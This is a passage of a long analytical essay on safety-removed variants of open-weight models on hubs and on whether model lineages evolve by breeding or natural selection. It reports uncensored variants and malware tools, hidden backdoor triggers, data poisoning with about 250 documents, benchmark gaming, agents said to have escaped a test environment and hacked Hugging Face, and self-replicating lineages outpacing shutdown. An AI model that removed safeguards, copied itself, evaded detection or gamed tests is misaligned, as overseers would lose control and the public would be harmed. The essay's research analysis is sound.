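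Many variants may have no public copy outside Hugging Face. Lin and colleagues searched five other platforms for their 11,598 models and found 3,826 of them, or 33%, nearly all on two of the platforms. They searched by model and uploader name, so they would have missed renamed copies. They also did not search the registry of a popular program for running models at home, which 10a Labs considers one of the two main channels for variants.

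Redistribution has a similar weakness because a few accounts supply many of the copies. If the three largest accounts disappeared, the average number of compressed copies per original would fall from 2.4 to 1.1, which is why 10a Labs describes redistribution as the narrowest point in the supply. But quantizing a model takes little skill or computing power, so others could replace the lost copies as long as the originals remained available.

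One of these three accounts disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had collected its data, along with the account's models, including 936 compressed (quantized) copies of variants. 10a Labs reports that copies made from the account's files remain elsewhere, but does not say how many. It also does not explain why the account disappeared, and the owner may have deleted it. Since people seldom build on quantized models, most surviving copies of the same variants probably come from the producers' originals, not the missing files. Losing all 936 would reduce the average number of compressed copies per original from 2.4 to 2.1.

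Compressed copies may also matter less than one would expect from their number. Sokhansanj found that quantized repositories made up 47.5% of the total but received 10.1% of the downloads. The download share is probably too low, because the survey counted repositories that did not mention quantization as uncompressed. The busiest account in the survey had 21.5% of all downloads, and 10a Labs identifies the same account as the largest redistributor of compressed copies. Hugging Face's figures also leave out downloads from other registries.

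Hubs cannot delete copies that people have saved on their own machines, but other people cannot use those copies unless the owners share them. Removing every public copy could therefore make a variant much harder to obtain without eliminating it.

### What people use them for

People run most variants on their own computers, where neither the developer nor the hub can see what they ask. Researchers have therefore studied the software that people build on variants. 10a Labs searched GitHub, a site for sharing code, and found 1,643 applications that use or recommend a variant. General chatbots made up 37% of them, cybersecurity tools 16% and document-processing tools another 16%. The search also found 92 applications for sexual role-play or stories and nine for generating malware.

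10a Labs classed 411 of the 1,643 applications (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning that they were designed for hacking, fraud or malware, or for content that depends on the absence of safeguards. It classed the other 1,232 (75%) as ambiguous, meaning that they could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. The classification had no category for applications that were simply harmless.

A smaller study reached a very different figure. Two security professionals on Lin and colleagues' team reviewed 229 GitHub applications built on variants and judged most of them benign and only 14 (6%) malicious, all of them for sexual role-play or stories. The team also examined 52 websites that run on variants and classed 43 as malicious. Thirty-seven of the 52 offered sexual role-play, and ten offered help with hacking or malicious code. A high share of malicious sites was to be expected, because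 the team found the websites through directories of sexual chatbots and searches for uncensored services.

Much of the difference comes from what each team counted as malicious. 10a Labs also has a commercial interest in the subject. Built In's company profile *10a Labs* describes the firm as supplying intelligence and investigations to AI and technology companies, which may pay more for such work if the threat looks serious. Its figures may still be right, and two university-based studies also found thousands of variants. But the 25% depends on an unchecked classification, and it describes what applications are designed for, not how often people use them. Most seem to have few users. The 1,643 applications have about 11,600 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks) in total, an average of about seven each.

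The supply of new variants does not seem to determine how many applications people build. Developers created about 30 applications a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The increase began in mid-2025, months before the automated removal program appeared, when the home-computer registry was becoming easier to use. The instructions for 43% of the applications mention that registry, while 14% mention direct downloads from Hugging Face. 30% of the applications use one family of variants that the registry offers by default. 10a Labs concludes that developers mostly use whatever is easiest to install. The timing fits this explanation but does not prove it.

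Some people have good reasons to want a model that does not refuse. Security researchers have to write and study attacks to defend against them, and ordinary models may refuse to help. Lin and colleagues found 413 variants promoted for offensive cybersecurity, which includes authorised testing as well as crime, and 390 for medicine and anatomy. A researcher at a US counterterrorism centre told NPR that police could use variants to simulate possible terrorist attacks. The developer of the automated removal program objects that a few large companies decide what AI may answer, and argues that if only powerful people had unrestricted models, their power would become permanent.

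Direct evidence of misuse is mostly anecdotal. NPR describes a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an uncensored model to research explosives for an attack, and a member of a cybercrime forum who wanted help with scam calls and was referred to the removal program. Neither case shows that the model made a crime possible. But the potential for harm grows as base models improve. Stokel-Walker reports that Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, a recent open-weight model, and found that it wrote working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts. In separate tests with its safeguards removed, it complied with every harmful request.

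Hugging Face took down one GLM-5.3 variant marketed for cyberattacks in early October 2026, but similar ones remained. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but said this was different from offering ready-made variants to everyone. By that argument, deleting public copies mainly hinders people who could not make their own. Automation has made that group smaller, and NPR reports that the program can finish in a few minutes. Even if hubs deleted every copy of a variant, anyone with the base model and a suitable computer could soon make another.

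## Whether derivatives evolve by natural selection or by breeding

People choose which AI models to copy, much as farmers choose which animals to breed. Safety-removed variants with many copies can be the hardest to get rid of, which resembles survival of the fittest, but those copies also exist because people made them. Breeding and natural selection both change a population through selection, but in breeding, people set the criteria and can change them.

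### Lewontin's conditions on a hub

In *Darwin's LLMs*, the blogger bturtel says that language models on Hugging Face already meet Lewontin's three conditions. Two of them, variation and heredity, are easy to confirm. Derivatives differ in their skills, languages and refusals, and they keep so much of their parents' weights that software can often identify a derivative's parent. Heredity is weaker for some traits than for others, though. A fine-tune nearly always keeps its parent's grammar but may lose some of its refusals.

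A few models have hundreds of derivatives and most have none. This meets the condition about reproduction only if the models' own traits cause part of the inequality. A model can also become popular because a famous company released it or because a program installs it by default. People often re-upload popular models to Hugging Face unchanged, which allows a natural test. If two identical files had very different numbers of derivatives, their weights could not explain the difference.

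bturtel also answers the objection that models cannot evolve because they depend on people to copy them. Viruses cannot reproduce without a host cell either, and they evolve quickly. That is a fair reply about dependence. However, a cell does not compare several viruses and copy the one with the best test results, which is roughly what people on a hub do with models.

### The Price equation

Even if all three conditions hold, selection may have only a small effect. An equation that George Price published in 1970 separates the effect of selection from everything else that changes a trait between generations. As Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, notes, it contains no reference to genetics or biology, so it applies to models as well as to mice. For the average of any measurable trait,

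change in the average = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w × Δz)/w̄

Here z is a parent's value for the trait, w is the number of derivatives it has, and w̄ is the average of w over all parents. Δz is the average difference between a parent's derivatives and the parent itself. Cov(w, z), the covariance, is positive if parents with high values tend to have more derivatives, and negative if they tend to have fewer. E is the average over all parents.

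The covariance term is the selection term, which depends on which models are copied more. The other term is the transmission term, which depends on how copies differ from their parents and gives more weight to parents with many derivatives.

Suppose a hub has three models, and the trait is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses.

| Parent | Refusal rate (z) | Derivatives (w) | w × z | Refusal rate of each derivative |
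|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.85 |
| B | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.1 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.05 |

The parents' average refusal rate is 0.60, and they average two derivatives each. The covariance is the average of w × z minus the product of the two averages, or 2.1/3 − 2 × 0.60 = −0.50. Dividing by 2 gives a selection term of −0.25. If the derivatives were exact copies, their average would be 0.35, because four of the six came from C. But every derivative's rate is 0.05 below its parent's, so the transmission term is −0.05 and the average falls from 0.60 to 0.30. Averaging the six derivatives' rates directly gives the same answer.

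The three parents also stay on the hub. The average refusal rate across all nine models is 0.40, so the models that users can find change less as a group than the difference between generations suggests.

A selection term can also arise by chance. If each of the six derivatives had been equally likely to come from any of the three parents, C would still have had four or more of them about 10% of the time. With so few models, the numbers alone could not show that people preferred C for its low refusal rate.

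The equation also separates altering a model from spreading the altered version, which are easy to confuse. When someone strips out a model's refusals, the change counts in the transmission term, because the derivative differs from its parent. When people then copy the stripped model more than others, the selection term becomes negative. Refusals could become rarer on a hub through either process alone, and the remedies would differ.

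### Data for estimating the two terms

To estimate the selection term on a real hub, researchers would need a list of the models available on some date, a refusal test for each, and a count of each model's derivatives over, say, the following year. They would have to include models with no derivatives, because omitting them would change both the covariance and the average. A merge could count as a fraction of a derivative for each parent, equal to that parent's share of the blend.

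Most models on Hugging Face have no parent listed, so researchers would have to reconstruct many of the links between models from the weights. If people who build on safety-removed variants are less willing to name their source, counting only declared links would understate how many descendants those variants have.

Estimating the transmission term requires running the same test on parents and their derivatives. In Han and Takahashi's audit, the safety scores of the nine ordinary fine-tunes fell by an average of about 1.6 points, but such a small, varied and hand-picked sample cannot establish even whether the term is positive or negative for the whole hub.

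Quantizations need separate treatment because people run them but hardly ever build on them. An estimate of what users encounter should include them and weight every model by use, while most quantizations could be left out when estimating what later models inherit.

People who make derivatives change models on purpose, so transmission could easily outweigh selection. The shared shift that Laufer and colleagues found in siblings' descriptions would also count as transmission.

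### Hendrycks on selfish AI

Both terms of the Price equation have the same values whether a person, a program or nobody does the selecting, so the equation cannot settle whether derivatives evolve by natural selection or by breeding. The dispute began with an argument by Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, about where competition between AI developers would lead.

The argument's first premise is that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competing companies and armed forces have to adopt whatever works best. The second is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, which Hendrycks defines as behaviour that helps an organism or a program to spread its own information, often at the expense of others. Such behaviour requires no bad intentions. A male lion that kills another male's cubs can mate with their mother sooner, so the behaviour spreads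 even though lions know nothing about genes.

Hendrycks imagines companies that give their AI agents different rules. An agent that must never break the law has fewer options than one that must only avoid being caught, so the less scrupulous agent will generally do better and more companies will adopt it. Developers who build considerate agents cannot prevent this on their own, since their competitors' agents will displace theirs. The change could be fast, because many AI generations can pass within one human generation. Traits can also be inherited without copying the weights, because a company that imitates a rival's design carries its traits forward.

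Most of this argument concerns autonomous agents that run businesses, whereas a model stored on a hub gains no descendants from the money it earns for a user unless someone decides to copy it. Hendrycks's distinction between being useful and only appearing useful applies more directly, since either can lead people to adopt a product. People often rely on benchmark scores to choose a base model, so a fine-tune that has learned to do well on the benchmark could attract derivatives without being any better at real work. That would be selection for a misleading trait, but still far from selection for power-seeking.

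### Domestication and Darwinian spaces

*The Selfish Machine?*, a 2025 paper by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, replies that Lewontin's conditions are too undemanding to support Hendrycks's conclusion. Many processes meet them, but only some produce selfish creatures. They use Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of a Darwinian space, which places every evolving population along several dimensions. Populations near one end are clear cases of evolution by natural selection, and others are marginal. Most computer viruses, for example, are marginal because they reproduce without mutating. The table applies five of the dimensions to model families.

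| Dimension | Clear case of Darwinian evolution | Model families on a hub |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of copying | High, with occasional errors | Copies can be exact, and people make most changes deliberately |
| New variation | Mostly small changes, made without foresight | Training towards a chosen result, sometimes in large steps |
| Direction of inheritance | From a few parents to their offspring | Usually from one parent, but merges can combine many, and models can learn from unrelated lineages |
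| Causes of success | Mainly the individual's own traits | The model's traits, its publisher's reputation and how easy it is to install |
| Specialised reproduction | Some cells reproduce the organism and others do not | Anyone can build on any downloadable model, though they rarely choose quantizations |

Boudry and Friederich consider intelligent direction the most important difference from natural selection. Engineers can predict some of the effects of a change, and they can replace a whole design at once. Hub records fit this description. In Laufer and colleagues' fine-tuning trees, only about a fifth of fine-tunes have a parent that is itself a fine-tune. The real share is probably higher, because many uploaders name the base model instead of the immediate parent. Even so, much of the population comes directly from developers' releases, which leaves selection among derivatives little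 time to accumulate changes.

In Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, Boudry and Friederich compare AI development to domestication. They distinguish domestic from feral animals by whether humans control their reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated, since many choose their own mates. People decide which dogs mate, and have long prevented dogs that attack humans from breeding. AI companies similarly favour obedient and helpful models, so fierce competition need not produce selfish ones. Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AI systems could be a grave danger if they went feral, reproducing and competing without human supervision.

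Models on a hub are domesticated if the test is who controls reproduction, since people make the copies. But the developer is no longer the breeder. A company can spend months training a model to refuse harmful requests and then have no say in which derivatives people build on. Breeding for docility protects the public only if the breeders want docile models, and people who remove a model's safeguards want one that doesn't refuse.

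### Husbandry or ecology

In *Evolvable AI*, published in April 2026 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warn about AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish a breeder scenario, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises in an open environment and human control erodes.

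Experiments with simple programs give Müller and colleagues reason to fear ecosystems of evolving AI. In a system called Tierra, small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time, and no person chose among them. Parasites evolved, and then parasites of the parasites. None of those programs was intelligent, so the researchers argue that evolving AI could be dangerous long before it matched human abilities.

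*Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, by Boudry, presents at length the objections of Müller and colleagues to Boudry and Friederich. They argue that the domestication account assumes central control. When weights are open, copying and altering them takes few resources, and users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which models succeed. They say this looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". A company may select for docility, but platforms may later select for engagement or for evading filters. They add that breeding animals for traits such as milk and coat colour did not make them harder to control, whereas AI developers select for intelligence, the advantage that lets people control animals.

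Boudry replies that selection by many separate people is still breeding. Medieval crops and most dog breeds came from the uncoordinated decisions of thousands of people, many of whom did not realise they were selecting anything. Someone who develops a model for cyberattacks is also breeding it for a purpose, so the harm comes from that person's intentions. Boudry thinks breeders' varied preferences even make it less likely that all models will converge on one dangerous type. A shorter version of the case, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, appeared in Quillette in May 2026, and the *Proceedings* later published a commentary by Boudry.

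Boudry applies the same reasoning to automated systems. Müller and colleagues regard the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which AI agents rewrite their own code, as a step towards an ecosystem. But its designers chose the programming tests that determine which agents have offspring, and automating breeding does not by itself turn it into natural selection. *Nature-Inspired Population-Based Evolution of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise evolves populations of up to 40 language models on tasks that its researchers selected.

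Boudry's description fits most copying on hubs better. A producer decides to remove a model's refusals, and a redistributor decides to compress the result. People's purposes also differ widely, and Li and colleagues found that the weights of sibling models move in largely separate directions. This divergence fits the comparison with dog breeds better than it fits a convergence on selfishness.

However, people's choices can spread traits that nobody chose. Breeders who wanted bulldogs with flat faces also got dogs that struggle to breathe. If the best fine-tunes for mathematics happen to refuse fewer harmful requests, people who choose them only for their mathematics will still lower the average refusal rate of the next generation, making the selection term for refusals negative.

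Deleting models can have a similar effect. Suppose a hub has 100 safety-removed variants, 80 with "uncensored" in their names and 20 with ordinary names. If moderators find 90% of the labelled variants but only 10% of the others, 8 labelled and 18 unlabelled ones remain. The share with ordinary names rises from 20% to 69%, although the moderators wanted to eliminate both kinds. If people then copy the surviving files along with their names, the next generation will be harder to find too. Müller and colleagues make this argument about attempts to control evolving AI in general, which they compare to antibiotics that select for resistant bacteria.

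A population can therefore have human breeders and still change in ways none of them intended. Husbandry and ecology each describe part of what happens on a hub. But neither example involves a model whose own actions increase its number of copies, the ability that made Tierra's parasites possible.

### The exchange of July 2026

In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) turned to the limits of breeding. Breeders can judge complex AI systems only by their "phenotype", meaning their outward behaviour, and behavioural tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. A breeding programme could therefore go wrong even if it never became an ecosystem. The trade-off between a system's usefulness and its controllability would make this more likely.

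Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, accepts that developers may be able to judge only outward behaviour, but replies that breeders have nearly always worked this way. People bred dogs for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. This precedent is less reassuring for models on a hub because a model, unlike a dog, can be given a hidden trigger. Qi and colleagues' fine-tuned model kept most of its refusals until a request contained the trigger phrase, and people who copy such a model cannot select against behaviour they have never seen.

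Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, analyse a related failure mathematically. In their model, each individual in a lineage chooses between two actions, and only one of the actions succeeds in any generation. If action a succeeds with probability p, the lineage grows fastest when a fraction p of its members choose a. When the fraction is f instead, the growth it loses per generation is

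loss = p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

Suppose option a succeeds 70% of the time, but the test used to select new variants rewards choosing it 90% of the time. A lineage that satisfies the test perfectly loses 0.154, so it grows by about 14% less each generation than it could. Trying more variants per generation only gets the lineage to the wrong target sooner, even as its test results improve. In the model, natural selection can eventually correct the mistake because it acts on what succeeds, but this may be slow. Someone who tries hundreds of merges and keeps the one with the highest benchmark score runs the same risk.

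In the July exchange, Müller and colleagues also argue that deceptive AI systems could gain leverage over people and, through it, the ability to reproduce with heritable variation. Boudry responds that deception evolves only if it helps the deceiver leave more copies, and that a chatbot doesn't gain copies by misleading a user. On a hub, misleading a user usually doesn't help a model reproduce, but deception that inflates its benchmark scores could.

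Müller and colleagues argue that when experts disagree and the possible outcomes include the collapse of society, governments should act on the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. Boudry objects that avoiding a technology also has downsides, citing nuclear power and genetically modified crops, but still supports Müller and colleagues' proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents. Their remaining disagreement is mainly about how soon such agents will exist. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, or broke into other computers to make copies.

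### Language models that replicate themselves

A model that copies its own weight file exactly has reproduced, but its descendants cannot evolve because they do not vary. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, therefore tested methods that allow variation. The main one uses a short text as the genome:

1. A control program, which Hintze calls the box, runs the text as computer code.
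2. The code builds a small language model and trains it to reproduce the text.
3. The box prompts the new model, which writes the text out one character at a time and sometimes makes a mistake.
4. The box runs the new version of the text, and the cycle starts again with any mistakes included.

Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the original 1,791-byte text, which built a model with about 1.2 million weights. The model had viable children and grandchildren. In each generation, 14 or 15 of the 20 copies were exact, and the mutations in the others were all fatal because almost any change broke the code. Hintze then added comments, which the computer ignores when it runs the code. A spelling mistake in one comment appeared in all 20 of the mutant's copies, and in all 20 copies made by one of those, so the models could pass on mutations.

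To test selection, Hintze started a population of 100 from a deliberately poor replicator that copied itself exactly only 5.5% of the time. Each model had the same amount of computing to use. Those that needed less of it for training could make more copies, and those that copied accurately had more viable ones. After 16 generations the share of exact copies had risen to 92%, mostly because of two mutations that had spread to every viable model. No one scored the models for quality, so this was natural selection, though in a contained, artificial environment.

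An earlier population, in which faster replicators became parents more often, died out. A mutant that barely trained its model took 99 of the 100 parent slots, and its offspring could not reproduce.

Adaptation to a task involved a breeder. In one lineage, 64 letters controlled a simulated agent that had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. At each step, the breeder, a program, kept a high-scoring child that could still reproduce, and the score rose from 0.475 to a perfect 1.0 in 107 steps. Parts of the genome that were not under selection decayed. A story in another lineage shrank from 2,141 bytes to 1,282 over 300 steps, and a third lineage went from answering 100 factual questions to 84. Refusals could decay the same way if people kept building on derivatives without testing them, though even the deepest known lineages on Hugging Face have only about 40 generations.

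Hintze also used the weights themselves as the genome. Each model wrote a program that copied its weights and changed a few at random. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out because the changes broke the copying program. At lower rates, average accuracy on the block task rose from 50% but stalled at 57% to 60%. In twelve populations, a mutation disabled the line of code that made the random changes. The models then copied themselves perfectly, so these populations stopped evolving. Mutations are usually harmful, so selection favours more accurate copying, and a program, unlike an organism, can copy itself perfectly.

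Larger models contain far too much knowledge to fit into a short genome, so a parent has to train its child. Hintze trained Qwen3-0.6B-Base, which has 0.6 billion weights, to write out the genome, then used it as a parent. A child trained on 2 billion tokens (pieces of text) from this parent learned to copy the genome well, but on standard tests it recovered only about a third of the parent's advantage over guessing. Training the child took about two days on a rented data-centre processor. Training a population of 100 children to a higher standard would take about four and a half years on one consumer graphics card. A model this small also cannot write the genome for itself, and the smallest that succeeded had 27 billion weights.

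Hintze concludes that large, capable models are not evolving this way today. Teaching takes too many resources and loses too much knowledge, while copying the weights with random changes tends to destroy the lineage or end its variation.

But Hintze did not test copying a model's weights and fine-tuning the copy, the method closest to what happens on a hub. Fine-tuning supplies the variation that exact copying lacks. It also takes less computation than teaching a new model and is less likely than random changes to break the model. Hintze calls this possibility "Lamarckian self-modification", after the old theory that organisms pass on what they acquire during life. People already fine-tune copies of large models every day. The finding about large models therefore applies to those that would have to reproduce unaided, and does not rule out rapid change in lineages that people maintain.

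### What would turn breeding into an ecosystem

In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter published on 10 July 2026, Rana and Singh (2026) ask for a way to recognise the change from one scenario to the other. They propose that assessors look for five properties in both the model and the whole system around it. The table compares those properties with present hubs.

| Property | Hubs today | What an ecosystem would require |
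|---|---|---|
| Reproduction without human action | People start the copying, though some automate parts of it | Agents obtain computing power and start new copies |
| Lasting inheritance | Present in weights and adapters | Nothing further |
| Variation | People fine-tune, merge and compress models | Agents alter their own copies |
| Selection | People's preferences, benchmark scores and deletions | Success depends mainly on gaining resources and avoiding shutdown |
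| Access to the outside world | None for a stored file, but often some for an agent that runs on it | Agents keep their access without anyone's approval |

Derivatives already inherit traits from open weights, which an agent can copy and alter without breaking into a developer's servers. Breeding would give way to natural selection if people lost control over the copying. A person who tells an agent to fine-tune ten models and publish the best is still a breeder. But if the agent then rented servers, started altered copies of itself and let the copies that earned the most pay for the next generation, people would no longer be choosing the parents.

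A reader's comment on Boudry's second essay cites an incident in which OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. The agents gained access to machines nobody had assigned to them, but the comment doesn't describe a succession of altered copies. The incident is evidence for one of the five properties and perhaps part of another.

Rana and Singh would allow a system to be released only if it stays within fixed limits, such as not acquiring cloud computing autonomously and not deploying itself without supervision. They would also require developers to keep lineage records of adapters, merges, prompts and memories. An inspector could check these rules, but they contain no numerical threshold.

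As with an epidemic, a feral lineage can keep growing only if each running copy starts, on average, more than one other before someone shuts it down. If a copy starts a new one every ten days on average and defenders find it after five, it leaves half a copy on average, and the lineage dies out. If they take twenty days, it leaves two, and the number of copies doubles with each generation. The average number of new copies per copy would change over time, because the copies that defenders found last would leave the most descendants, and any inherited trait that had helped them hide would become more common.

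## Whether released weights are a germline: where the comparison holds and where it fails

An animal's body is a huge population of cells descended from one ancestor, and most of them cooperate for as long as the animal lives. Some people see this as a reason for optimism about AI. If trillions of cells can work together without a central authority, perhaps large numbers of AI systems can too.

*Align to flourish*, the mission statement of the AI start-up Softmax, sets out this hope. Softmax considers individuals aligned when they share fundamental goals. Liver cells and muscle cells do different work, but in Softmax's account they share the goal of keeping the organism healthy. The company wants AI agents to learn this kind of cooperation, which it calls organic alignment, by playing simulated games. It plans to start with small groups, move on to groups of groups, and eventually include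 people. Softmax contrasts this with "hierarchical" alignment, in which an AI system obeys a person or a set of rules. This fails when the person or the rules are wrong, which Softmax expects to happen more often as AI systems get smarter.

Complex bodies grow by cell division, so their cells start out as genetic copies of each other. A skin cell leaves no offspring of its own, but the eggs or sperm contain the same genes, so genes that make skin cells serve the body can spread. Softmax instead describes individual cells that learn to come together, but Howe and colleagues point out that groups formed this way have never evolved into organisms whose cells depend on the group to survive and reproduce. Some slime moulds, for example, gather from free-living cells when food runs out, and they have stayed simple. Cooperation sometimes breaks down even among the closely related cells of a complex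 body. According to Harvard Gazette's *Harvard talk envisions path to containing cancer* (2018), Athena Aktipis, who studies cancer from an evolutionary perspective, sees it as an inevitable by-product of cooperation among cells.

Early sequestration of the germline is one of the checks on such breakdowns, because it denies a selfish somatic lineage any place in the next generation. This suggests an objection to the optimistic argument:

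1. Many animals keep their cells cooperating partly by preventing offspring from inheriting changes in the soma.
2. When a developer releases a model's weights, later models can inherit a change that anyone makes to any copy.
3. The success of animal bodies is therefore weaker evidence about open-weight models than about models whose weights stay closed.

Several recent works use parts of this comparison. Cadotte (2026), in *Evolutionary AI Control*, draws on germline sequestration and cancer to propose controls for AI agents that copy themselves. *Machine Zygote* (2026) gives a simulated agent a germline and a soma, where "germline" means a role in the program. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, discusses AI alongside cancers that spread beyond the animals in which they began. None of them applies sequestration to open-weight models, and perhaps no published work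 does.

A simulation in *Interactive Alignment* (2026) offers some support for the worry behind the objection. Agents run by language models had to trade hops and barley to make beer. Each population started out uniform, for example with every agent altruistic and willing to enforce altruism in others. When the researchers let the populations drift, enforcement delayed the collapse of alignment but did not prevent it. Enforcement alone may therefore not be enough if the population can keep changing. However, the simulated economy was highly simplified and did not include fine-tunes made by different people.

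### What released weights share with a germline

Whether released weights count as a germline depends partly on how the term is defined. Rivas-Santisteban and Poyatos, in *Soma as transmission control in multicellular evolution*, define a germline by what it passes on, whatever its cells look like and wherever they are. A cell lineage belongs to the germline if its genetic changes can reach later generations of complete individuals, and to the soma if those changes stay within one individual's lifetime. Somatic tissue that grows into a new individual has therefore become a new germline.

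By this definition, every downloadable copy of a model is at least potentially germline, because later models can inherit any changes someone makes to it.

Other biologists use a narrower definition, which covers only cells committed to making eggs or sperm. No model file fits that definition, because the same file can be used both to answer questions and to make new models. Released weights are more like the cells of a very early embryo, which can still give rise to both germline and soma. There was therefore never a separate, protected compartment for publication to break open. While the weights were secret, the developer's control of its servers protected them instead.

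Rivas-Santisteban and Poyatos also treat the distinction between germline and soma as a matter of probability, since many mutations in germ cells never reach a later generation. Models on Hugging Face differ greatly in how likely they are to have descendants. People so rarely build on quantized models that these are close to soma, though nothing prevents it. Most fine-tunes start directly from the developers' own releases, but only out of habit. A single fine-tune can still become the ancestor of most of a model family, as happened with IBM's.

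Merges and adapters have a biological parallel too. Rivas-Santisteban and Poyatos distinguish transmission of a whole genome from "partitioned" transmission, in which only a fragment enters another germline. Bacteria do this when they pick up genes from unrelated neighbours, and viruses do it when their DNA becomes part of an animal's inherited genome. A fine-tune passes on a whole model, while a merge can bring in some changes from another lineage.

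### The original file stays the same

The phrase "a germline anyone can alter" is misleading in one respect. A mutation in a cell that will produce an animal's eggs changes what that animal passes on. Making a derivative leaves the parent model's file unchanged, so outsiders can add descendants to a family without altering the ancestor.

People who work with models can also avoid a kind of decay by starting again from the original weights, which survive alongside their derivatives. In organisms that reproduce without sex, a loss that reaches every member of the population is permanent because no intact copy remains to rebuild from. Geneticists call the build-up of such losses Muller's ratchet.

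Gilestro compares a stored ancestor to a seed bank, the store of dormant seeds from which a plant population can recover earlier types. In the six-generation experiment, merging with a lineage's own ancestor did less harm than merging with another lineage, but not merging at all did better than either. An ancestor may therefore be more useful to restart from than to merge with.

Keeping the original model helps only people who want what it contains. Someone looking for a model without refusals has no reason to go back to one that refuses. Someone can also delete an ancestor model from a hub.

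### A model family has no body to cheat

A selfish cell lineage gains at the expense of the body it shares with other cells. Suppose a healthy animal would have 100 offspring, and a lineage making up 1% of its cells would normally contribute to one of them. A mutation makes the lineage selfish, and it supplies 10% of the eggs, but the damage to the body cuts the animal's offspring to 80. The selfish lineage now has 8 offspring instead of 1, and the other lineages have 72 instead of 99. If the animal had set its germline apart before the mutation arose, the selfish lineage would have none. Its relatives in the germline would still lose 20 offspring because of the damage, so the selfishness would bring no reproductive benefit.

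A model family has nothing like the shared body in this example. If a variant with its safeguards removed becomes ten times as popular, the base model and its other derivatives still work, though they may lose users to it through ordinary competition. The harm falls mainly on people outside the family, such as fraud victims. Sequestration protects the members of a body from each other, and it did not evolve to protect outsiders.

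People who build on the same family of models may share a weak interest in preventing misuse, because they would all lose future base models if misuse of a few variants persuaded the developer to stop releasing weights. But the person who made a misused variant would bear only a small part of that loss, and all the existing files would still work.

The comparison with a body works better for a team of AI agents that one company runs. All the agents can start from identical weights, much as a body's cells all come from one egg, and the team can succeed or fail as a whole. An agent that changed so that it took more computing power for itself would be cheating in the biological sense. Rainey imagines something similar for whole businesses. If a portable AI system stored a firm's routines and knowledge, people could copy the system into new settings and recruit new staff around it, giving the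 firm descendants that resembled it. Market competition could then act on each business and its AI as a single unit.

Such a company could adopt a simple form of sequestration by starting every new team from the original file rather than from a copy that had changed in use. This works with downloaded weights as well as closed ones. Softmax's argument is about groups of agents that depend on each other, so open release weakens it mostly for groups that include altered copies from outside, and much less for a group whose operator chooses every member.

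### Routes back into new base models

Even if other people's changes can't alter a developer's existing weights file, they could reach the developer's next base model in at least three ways.

Distillation can pass on an old model's behaviour, though often imperfectly, to a new model that shares none of its weights. There is little evidence that developers distil outsiders' derivatives into new base models. A large developer would have little reason to imitate a derivative weaker than its own models, unless the derivative had a skill those models lacked.

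Model-generated training data offers a wider route from derivatives to later models. Gilestro reports that synthetic data made up over 98% of the material used to align frontier models in documented cases, but the developers' own models may have generated all of it. Output from derivatives could still contribute indirectly, because people publish it on the web and developers collect web pages for training.

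Even a small contribution to the training data might matter. Gilestro cites research in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to give a model a rare behaviour, whether it had 600 million weights or 13 billion. The larger models had trained on twenty times as much text, so the effect depended on the number of documents rather than their share of the data. If a derivative's output makes up one web page in a million, a developer who trains on 500 million pages will include about 500 of the derivative's pages. A filter that catches 90% of them would leave 50. But someone designed the poisoned documents to have an effect, so the same number of ordinary pages would probably do much less.

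Hidden traits seem unlikely to pass from a derivative's text to a model trained from scratch, because subliminal learning appears to require that the two models share a base. The new model could learn what the text openly expresses, such as a habit of complying with harmful requests, but probably not a preference hidden in lists of numbers. The risk would be greater if the developer continued training from old weights.

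Training heavily on model output can also remove knowledge. Gilestro repeatedly trained an image generator on its own output, and within fifteen generations it went from thirty kinds of image to one. When about 10% of each generation's training data was real images, it kept all thirty. In a simpler simulation, a population that adopted its own impoverished output as its standard never recovered what it had lost, even when it later received real data.

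Developers also adopt methods from people who modify open-weight models. In 2023, hobbyists working with Llama models found ways to make them handle longer texts than Meta had trained them for. Researchers refined these into a method called YaRN, which DeepSeek later used in its base models and OpenAI in gpt-oss. Both companies used the published technique without using any derivative's weights, so they did not inherit a derivative's unnoticed traits.

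Closed models do not have a perfect barrier either. Rainey describes today's large language models as systems that change and persist without having offspring. As developers retrain and update them, the models accumulate information from users, and later versions can keep what earlier ones acquired, which Rainey compares to Lamarckian inheritance. Whether the weights are open or closed, outside influences reach a new base model only through data and methods that its developer accepts, although the developer may not notice everything in the data. Plants have no such checkpoint, so a mutation that spreads through a shoot can enter the seeds if that shoot later flowers.

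### Life without an early germline

Complex organisms such as plants can do without early sequestration, and most kinds of multicellular life do. In Howe and colleagues' comparison, all the plants, fungi, red algae and brown algae formed their germ cells late. Only five groups set them apart early: molluscs, segmented worms, some green algae, vertebrates and their close relatives, and the group that includes insects and nematodes. *Mutations in coral soma and sperm imply lifelong stem cell renewal* lists sponges, flatworms, sea squirts and the group that includes corals among the animals in which biologists have not found germ cells set apart in the embryo.

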